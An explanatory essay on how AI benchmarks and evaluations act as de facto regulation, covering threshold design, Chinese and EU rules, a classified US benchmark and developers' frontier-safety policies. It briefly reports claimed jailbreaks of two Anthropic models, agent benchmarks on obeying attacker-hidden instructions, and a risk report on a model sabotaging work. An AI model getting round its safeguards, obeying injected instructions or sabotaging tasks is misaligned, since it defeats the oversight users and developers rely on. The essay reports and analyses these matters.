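# Who Sets, Checks and Maintains the Tests That Govern AI

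## What a benchmark is and how a score becomes a rule

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most current benchmarks test large language models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out longer jobs with tools such as a web browser. Researchers devised benchmarks to find out whether a new method worked better than an old one. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, soon began to advertise the scores. Governments and developers now also use test results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, closer scrutiny or a delay before release. A test used this way is a form of de facto regulation, because it constrains a company much as a legal rule would, even where no legislature or regulator has adopted it as one.

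### Tasks, answers, metric and score

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) starts from a frequently cited definition by Deborah Raji and colleagues, in which a benchmark is one or more datasets combined with a metric, together representing a task or a set of abilities. The dataset contains the questions and the reference answers, which define which responses are right. The metric turns a model's responses into a number. In a multiple-choice test, a program compares each response with the reference answer, and the score is the share that match.

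Many tasks have no single right answer. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), describes scoring these tasks with a rubric. The rubric is developed with subject experts and sets out what a response must contain to reach each scoring level. A person can apply it, but often another language model does. Because that model can mark badly, the guide advises evaluators to compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

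NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. A model that gets 92 of 200 questions right has scored 46 per cent on those 200, but its score on another 200 of the same kind can only be estimated, with a margin of error. A rule almost always concerns the wider class, because nobody outside the test cares about those particular 200 questions. NIST worked through the statistics using results from 22 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on three common benchmarks.

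### Evaluations, audits and standards

An evaluation is any structured test of a model, and a benchmark is one kind. Another is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. A third is an uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with a model's help than with, for example, an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that helps most when time, expertise or money is short. It also says they cannot meet every evaluation goal.

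AI testing has no settled vocabulary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others often call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

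An audit covers an organisation as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An evaluation might find that a model answers 46 per cent of some biology questions, while an auditor might ask whether the company tested the version it released and whether its managers saw the result before they approved the release. Brundage and colleagues say that audits work only if there is a meaningful set of safety and security standards to audit against.

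A technical standard is an agreed, documented way of doing something. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) uses NIST's definition, under which experts in a subject develop the standard and a recognised professional body typically approves and publishes it. To reach agreement, the International Organization for Standardization uses strict voting procedures and rules for balanced representation, while the Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus". Most standards are voluntary, although a statute or a court can give one legal force by referring to it. In other fields, Abdu and Jacobs observe, an evaluation checks a product against an agreed standard, but in AI the test has usually come before the standard.

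### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, while a safety benchmark measures whether it behaves harmfully or could enable harm. Some safety tests measure only behaviour. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the company's Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The second figure is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

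A benchmark can measure both usefulness and danger when the ability it tests is itself dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols for work with viruses. A vaccine researcher wants a high score, but a biosecurity official would see the same score as a warning. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of longer biology tasks that models perform with software tools, states that the abilities behind scientific advances also carry a risk of misuse. Its introduction describes biology benchmarks as essential for deciding when to activate safeguards.

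Cybersecurity works the same way, since the skill needed to find a flaw in a program is useful both for repairing it and for exploiting it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the two had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks, so the result counts there as evidence of danger, though it would be a selling point in an advertisement.

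A high score on such a test does not show how much a person could do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examined this by giving novices the questions from six biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some novices had a model's help and others did not, and the difference between their results measures what the model adds. Neither this method nor testing a model alone involves laboratory work.

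### Four choices behind one threshold

A threshold is the test result at which a rule or company policy requires some action. Much has to happen before a threshold exists. Suppose, for example, that a government asks a team of engineers for a test to identify models that are dangerous in biology.

The engineers must first decide which danger to test for. They might worry about a novice who wants to reproduce a known pathogen, a well-funded group that wants to design a new one, or a student who follows bad safety advice and causes an accident. They choose the novice. A model that helps only experts will now pass, however much it helps them. Anthropic draws a comparable line in its policy between a "CB-1" level for known chemical and biological weapons and a "CB-2" level for novel ones.

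Next the engineers need tasks that represent the danger. They write 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, because a computer can mark these in minutes. The test therefore leaves out how someone would obtain materials and whether they have the manual skill to use them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating marking favours qualities a machine can score over the ones evaluators care about. The engineers must also decide how much effort to put into prompting. The model scores 36 per cent with a plain prompt, which is closer to what a casual user would get, and 46 per cent with carefully tuned prompts, which is closer to what a determined user would get.

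The third choice is the threshold. In trials, novices with a search engine score 20 per cent and professional virologists score 40. The engineers set the threshold at 40 because they think a model should not give a novice expert-level advice. The model answers 92 of 200 questions correctly, and its score of 46 per cent is above the threshold. But the 95 per cent margin of error is about seven points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind plausibly lies anywhere from 39 to 53 per cent. A rule based on the score alone would cover the model, which gives the public the benefit of the doubt, while a rule that requires confidence that the true figure exceeds 40 would not, which favours the developer.

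Real thresholds often leave more to judgement than this one. Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The last step is to decide what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The developer might have to publish the result, block some biology questions, wait for outside testing or withhold the model altogether. Blocking biology questions would also stop many legitimate virologists from getting answers. The consequence affects where the threshold should be set, because a low threshold makes sense if crossing it leads only to a second look, but much less sense if it leads to a ban.

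Engineers could make all four choices in a week, in good faith and with a technical reason for each. But these are still policy decisions, because each one shifts risks or burdens from some people to others, and measurement can't determine who should bear them. If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, restriction is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51. If it is only 5 times as bad, the chance has to exceed 1 in 6. Better testing can improve the estimate of the chance, but the ratio is a judgement about what people should have to put up with. Abdu and Jacobs describe "hidden governance decisions" in the design of evaluations, including whose safety counts, which capabilities matter, and which languages and cultural norms deserve respect.

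### Setting, checking and maintaining

Three jobs follow from the example, and different bodies can hold them.

Setting a test means making the four choices. Even this job can be divided among organizations. For example, a university might write the questions, a ministry might pick the threshold, and a company might decide what to do when a model crosses it.

Someone has to check whether a test's questions represent the danger, whether the developer ran the test properly, and whether the model got the reported score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version and settings, since outsiders cannot verify a result without them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

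Maintaining a test means correcting its mistakes, replacing questions that have leaked, and retiring it once it no longer distinguishes between models. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) treats this as a separate job and gives criteria for withdrawing a flawed benchmark in whole or in part. In the invented example, maintenance changes the outcome. Suppose a reviewer finds that 15 of the 200 reference answers are wrong, and that the model lost the mark on 12 of those questions despite answering correctly. With the answers corrected, and no change on the other three, the model's score rises from 92 to 104, or 52 per cent, and the plausible range now runs from about 45 to 59. With only the reference answers changed, the model now crosses the threshold under either wording of the rule.

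### What oversight of ordinary regulation includes

Public regulators also turn measurements into duties, and air quality is a close parallel. In the Clean Air Act, the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits for common pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The agency proposes a limit, takes public comments and explains its final choice. Companies, states and campaign groups can challenge the limit in federal court. Amendments in 1977 required a review every five years, but the agency has often missed that deadline.

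The five features in that example recur across much of ordinary regulation, and each suggests a question to put to an AI test.

| Feature | What it usually involves | Question for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A legislature gives a named body a defined power | Who authorised this body to set the test or the threshold? |
| Public comment | The body publishes a draft and takes objections before it decides | Could the people affected object beforehand? |
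| Stated reasons | The body explains its choice and answers the main objections | Has anyone explained why these tasks, and why this score? |
| Appeal | An affected party can take the decision to a court or tribunal | Who can overturn a wrong result? |
| Periodic review | The body revisits the rule on a schedule | Who must revisit the test, and when? |

Regulators do not always meet this standard. They skip public comment in emergencies, for instance, and a right of appeal is of little use to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. Still, these features do constrain regulators. A US court can strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", and Abdu and Jacobs describe protection against arbitrary choices as a common source of legitimacy where unelected officials make policy. Standards bodies lack a legislature's mandate and partly make up for this with open participation and formal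 consensus.

AI testing already includes parts of the process US regulators use to make binding rules. NIST, for example, gave the public 60 days to comment on its draft benchmark guidance. But the guidance is voluntary, and NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments, whereas regulators normally publish comments on proposed binding rules.

### The dispute

Few people in this debate want to do without tests. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) calls benchmarks the main way public institutions can influence AI they did not build. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) replies, in effect, that regulation based on unsound benchmarks is unreliable. Abdu and Jacobs object instead that evaluations acquire authority without the deliberation that gives standards theirs. The disagreement is over who should set, check and maintain the tests, and how much of the oversight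 of ordinary regulation should apply to them.

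## Where test results already decide what developers may do

An AI test works as a rule only if a developer has to do something, or stop doing something, because of the result. *The Benchmark Ceiling* sets a lower bar, describing a model's score as "in effect, a governance instrument" because developers put it in press releases, regulatory filings cite it, and people use it to rank competing systems. Laws and company policies attach such requirements to test results in different ways. Some fix the test or the pass mark, while others leave both to an official or the developer. The consequence can be anything from a paragraph in a report to a ban on launching.

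### China's pass mark

China comes closest to using a benchmark as an ordinary rule. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of any public generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people, and register the service with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, specifies how to do the assessment.

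The developer must hold a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. It draws at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that succeeded the document in November 2025, follows the same design. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it binds developers through the registration requirement.

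The pass mark is less strict than it looks, because the developer writes the questions. The 90 per cent threshold sets how many answers must be acceptable, but not how hard the questions are. Two companies with equally risky models could therefore get quite different results by writing different question banks. A model that would answer 89 per cent of such questions acceptably also has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck on a random sample of 1,000.

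A developer that passes its own test can still face further demands from the state, so the published score is only a minimum. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert reactions by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), includes a short comparison with China by Matt Petit of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Petit writes that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires safety evaluations before release and demands political alignment.

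### Testing duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets large penalties for breaching its testing duties but does not require a particular score on any benchmark. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must work with measurement bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks. These duties do not apply yet.

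The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Article 51 creates a class of models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and benchmarks are among the tools for judging that. But the only number in the article is a training threshold, under which the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer can estimate that total before the model is finished, and the estimate doesn't require agreement on which questions a test should include.

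The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, its size, the amount of training data and the number of business users in the EU. A good score can therefore help bring a model under the extra duties, but no particular score does so automatically.

The Commission may change the computing threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the class. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Classification therefore has much of the oversight of ordinary regulation, including a legal mandate and a way to contest the result.

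Developers have much more freedom in choosing safety tests. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to include adversarial testing, but it doesn't name the tools. Until a harmonised European standard exists, developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Developers that don't sign must show another adequate way of complying.

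The Code's safety chapter lets the developer choose from several testing methods, including question sets, longer tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. The developer also defines its own risk tiers based on what a model can do, and decides in advance what would make a risk acceptable. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similarly safe to one already on the market or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none suitable.

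In effect the developer chooses its own tests, and the Commission decides afterwards whether they were good enough. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to back that decision with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. These powers are only four months old, but fines that large give a developer good reason to take its tests seriously, even though it chose them.

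### The classified benchmark in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

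Under the order, a developer that takes part lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners", a selected group that gets early access partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. Press reports and expert comment have often described this as 30 days before public release, but the public launch could come after the release to partners.

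The order gives officials no power to require any of this. Section 3(c) rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Section 5(c) says the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order, though it can decline to cooperate. Other companies and the public have even less information, because officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

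The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, "with no outside validation". Courts, competitors and outside scientists cannot see the standard, which is more unusual than the double role, since many regulators apply rules they wrote. If the benchmark contains the kind of marking error described earlier, the people best placed to notice may never see the questions. There is a real case for secrecy, stronger for the questions than for the threshold, because publishing a test of hacking ability would tell attackers what to work on and let developers train for it.

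Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry still did not know which models or thresholds it covered. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a left-right coalition that wanted the text published. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it applied to.

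All that is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the White House meetings, who told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the learned numbers that make them work. If this account is right, two models with the same score on the NSA's benchmark could be treated differently because one is open and the other closed.

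#### Two models held back in June

The Commerce Department had already restricted two models by other means, placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after the order. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), published that day, an administration official said the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, that is, to have made it ignore its safeguards. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

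According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

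On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to named organisations. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days of private negotiation. The government never published a criterion that the model had failed, and Anthropic had no formal way to appeal.

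The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, but more mildly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 26 June announcement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

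Critics on the left and right concluded that the scheme is effectively mandatory. The progressive Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only", because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a de facto involuntary regime of licensing and preapproval. Commerce did not need formal licensing, because it used export-control powers it already had, and OpenAI complied with a request. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly stop an attempt, which may well be right about a formal licence.

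The June episodes are strong evidence that the government can hold back a model, but weak evidence that a benchmark result can cause it to do so. Both restrictions began more than a month before the classified process was due, and the Fable 5 controls followed a single reported jailbreak. As far as outsiders can tell, no threshold was involved. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the government benchmark as "scaffolding" for a mandatory regime that does not exist yet, which fits the dates better. If officials start asking developers to hold back models because they have crossed the NSA's threshold, the benchmark will have become a rule in practice, though the secrecy would make that hard for outsiders to confirm.

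### Thresholds in company policies

The leading developers had tied test results to safeguards before the White House issued its executive order. Will LaRivee, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, suggests that the order "arguably formalizes activity underway" at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies publish policies that describe dangerous levels of capability and the protections required at each level.

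The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the framework's two levels without using a score. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open up new routes.

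OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards for its Astra model because it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. After new test results and expert assessments, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, and then ran more evaluations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given to any model. According to OpenAI, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

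"Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than either wording of the rule in the invented virology test, because doubt alone is enough to meet it. OpenAI used that standard in its first announcement. In its second, it used a firmer one, saying that Astra "meets" the threshold.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results, and it could have judged them differently. For instance, the company decides what counts as "many" well-protected systems. A developer also gets some publicity from announcing that its model is unusually powerful. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) sorts its biology evaluations by whether they bear on the High or the Critical level, so readers can at least see which tests informed each judgement.

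OpenAI has also left itself a way to relax the rules. When it revised the framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

#### Anthropic's move away from fixed tests

Anthropic's policy has come to rely more on judgement over three years. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Early versions also required the company to use particular tests, including a set of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

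In October 2024, on the page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed ways it had failed to follow that policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced the specified tasks with others that it thought were better. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

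Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves a great deal to judgement. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, says that the company cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The lower biological and chemical threshold, for example, applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Somebody must decide what counts as significant help, whatever evidence Anthropic has.

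Even the most numerical threshold requires judgment. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to cross it is for progress to run at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic must then judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration, which no benchmark could establish alone, since hiring more people or buying more chips could also have caused it.

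Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic has also stopped promising to meet the strictest protections on its own. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

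Flexibility has also let a developer act on its doubts without concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, but acknowledged that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

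Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words, and the company uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of those levels.

All three companies can rewrite these policies. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its board approves changes and the company publishes them, but nobody outside the company has to agree. Some revision is healthy, because a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger by 2026. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or because the change suited the company.

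State law has started to limit this freedom. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for that law, for New York's RAISE Act and for the EU AI Act. But Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a commitment in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically carry the force of law.

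### Buyers and other users of scores

Benchmarks could also constrain developers if customers refused to buy models that scored badly. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how people use the scores, from interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. They generally treated a score as a sign of how one model compared with another, but disagreed on whether it was enough to act on.

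Academic researchers mostly found public benchmarks good enough for tracking progress. People who built products or worked on policy often did not, and some were also dissatisfied with tests their own organisations had written for a specific job. They said the unsatisfactory benchmarks had poorly defined goals or did not resemble real use.

Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and a purchasing department might behave differently from the engineers who advise it. Still, the interviews are some evidence that test scores don't dictate what buyers choose. A weak score may keep a model off a shortlist, but a buyer who distrusts the test can ignore the score, whereas a developer facing the European Commission can't.

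### How far "regulation" is the right word

The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Does it name a test? | Does it name a score? | Who chooses the test? | What follows from the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Risks and number of questions only | Yes, 90 per cent acceptable answers | The developer, subject to official review | The developer needs the assessment to register a public service |
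| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | No | The provider, until standards exist | The provider must declare the system's accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55, with the Code of Practice | No, only types of test | No, only an amount of computing power | The developer, subject to the Commission | Extra duties, with possible fines or withdrawal |
| US executive order and August framework | A classified benchmark | A classified threshold | Federal officials, led by the NSA director on the threshold | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
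| Anthropic's policy | No | No | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, as its executives judge |
| OpenAI's framework | No | No | OpenAI | No deployment until safeguards are in place |

China's requirements and the EU AI Act are regulation, since public authorities adopted them. The phrase "de facto regulation" applies to the specific test questions that a developer picks to comply with them. No legislature or regulator chose those questions, yet they help decide whether a model can go on sale. This is the strongest case for calling tests de facto regulation, and it is easy to miss because the law around the tests looks complete.

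There is a moderate case that test results under company policies decide what developers may do. Astra's results led to stronger safeguards, and doubts about Opus 4.6 led to a published risk report, so the tests affect what companies do. But a company policy is less binding than a legal rule, which applies even to those who would rather not follow it. The company writes the threshold, interprets the result and can amend the policy, so it is constrained mainly by its reputation and its staff, except where a law such as SB 53 holds it to what it has published.

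The case is weakest so far for the American benchmark. The US government has shown that it can delay a model, and developers would be unwise to treat its requests as optional. The order's critics are right about that power, but their claims about the benchmark are premature, because public evidence does not yet show that a test result decides when the government makes those requests.

The claim also holds better for testing in general than for benchmarks. Most of these decisions rest on a mixture of scores, red-teaming and expert opinion that somebody has to weigh. Only China's standard makes a published score decisive, and developers write the test questions under that standard.

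## Who writes, runs and pays for the tests

Developers who can choose their own tests rarely write all of them. The scores in a release announcement may come from a university benchmark, a non-profit's test, a commercial leaderboard and evaluations that only the developer has seen. Few of these test makers control every step, from writing the questions to publishing the scores.

The choice of test can decide which model looks safest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked the same 12 models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which is no better than chance. The four benchmarks cover different dangers, such as helping with a harmful request and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, so all four could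 be accurate. But a developer that has to report only one benchmark has a good chance of finding one on which its model ranks well.

Whoever runs a test also shapes the result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tried different combinations of questions and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks. Changing the scoring method affected the safety estimates more than changing the questions did, and models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places.

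### What each kind of maker controls

University researchers have the most control over a test before they publish it. They choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but afterwards anyone can download the test and run it differently, and the researchers may never find out. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any developer had used it.

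Writing such a test can be slow and expensive. Another interviewee, who worked on mental health, needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking to get clinical experts to agree on which answers were harmful. Public money pays for some university work on testing. Carnegie Mellon University announced in September 2024 that NIST had awarded it $6 million for a centre on testing and evaluating AI.

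Developers have the most control overall. They choose which outside tests to run before release, how much effort to put into them and which scores to publish. They also write their own tests. The industry staff whom Li and colleagues interviewed relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety decisions, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, and developers' system cards do report some public tests. Still, the tests outsiders can inspect may not be the ones that matter most inside a company.

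Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio usually write and run their own tests and keep most of the questions private. They depend largely on philanthropic money, and on developers for access to unreleased models. Commercial firms do similar work for customers, who often include the developers.

An industry consortium spreads control among its members. MLCommons, whose members include AI developers and chipmakers, produces the AILuminate safety benchmark. The first full version, from December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons published half for practice and kept the rest hidden. A set of AI models judges the responses. A tested model earns a "good" grade, the middle of the scale, if it produces between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable responses as a reference system built from existing models. That grade therefore depends on how safe other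 models already are.

### Eight influential tests

The table covers four capability tests (the first four rows), a popularity ranking and three tests of safety or dangerous knowledge. A procedure or funder may exist even where the entry is "unknown".

| Test | Author | Funder | Who holds the answers | Who runs it on new models | Corrections or appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with about 1,000 contributors | Scale AI sponsored prizes for questions; other funding unknown | Public, apart from a private set that the organisers keep | Developers, Scale AI and independent testers | Organisers invited error reports in 2025; appeals unknown |
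| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with mathematicians it hired | OpenAI, for the original set | Epoch AI and OpenAI, apart from a set that Epoch AI keeps to itself | Epoch AI and some developers | Unknown |
| SWE-bench | Researchers at Princeton and Chicago; OpenAI helped to make the "Verified" version | Supporters listed on its site include OpenAI and Anthropic | Public | Mostly developers | Users can report faults publicly; appeals unknown |
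| METR's time horizon | METR | Mainly donations | METR, with some tasks public | METR | METR publishes revised versions; appeals unknown |
| Arena leaderboard | Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project | Investors and customers, including developers | No answer key, because users vote | Arena | Published rules for listing models; appeals unknown |
| MLCommons AILuminate | MLCommons working groups | MLCommons and its members | MLCommons holds the hidden prompts and the scoring system | MLCommons | Unknown |
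| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and academic partners | Unknown for the test itself; SecureBio relies largely on philanthropy | SecureBio | SecureBio and developers with access | Unknown |
| DualChem | Scale AI, with a US government centre | Unknown | Held back from the public; exact holder unknown | Scale AI, at launch | Unknown |

These tests measure different things. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult academic questions. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to a question they typed and asks which they prefer, so the public both writes the questions and judges the answers.

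A few organisations are involved in more than one test. Scale AI helped write Humanity's Last Exam and DualChem, and the Center for AI Safety helped with Humanity's Last Exam and the virology test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, helped make a version of SWE-bench and has supported SWE-bench's team. Branford and Kraft criticise the FrontierMath arrangement, which OpenAI and Epoch AI kept quiet until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test.

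The eight tests are weakest in the last column. Users can report a faulty question to some makers, but none of the tests has a known way to take a disputed score to anyone other than the maker. This matters little for a research benchmark, but more if a government or a company uses the score to restrict a model.

### Governments as test-makers

Governments write some tests, commission others and publish advice on how to test. The main US body for unclassified work is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it the current name in 2026.

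NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Under agreements that NIST announced in May 2026, the centre can test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

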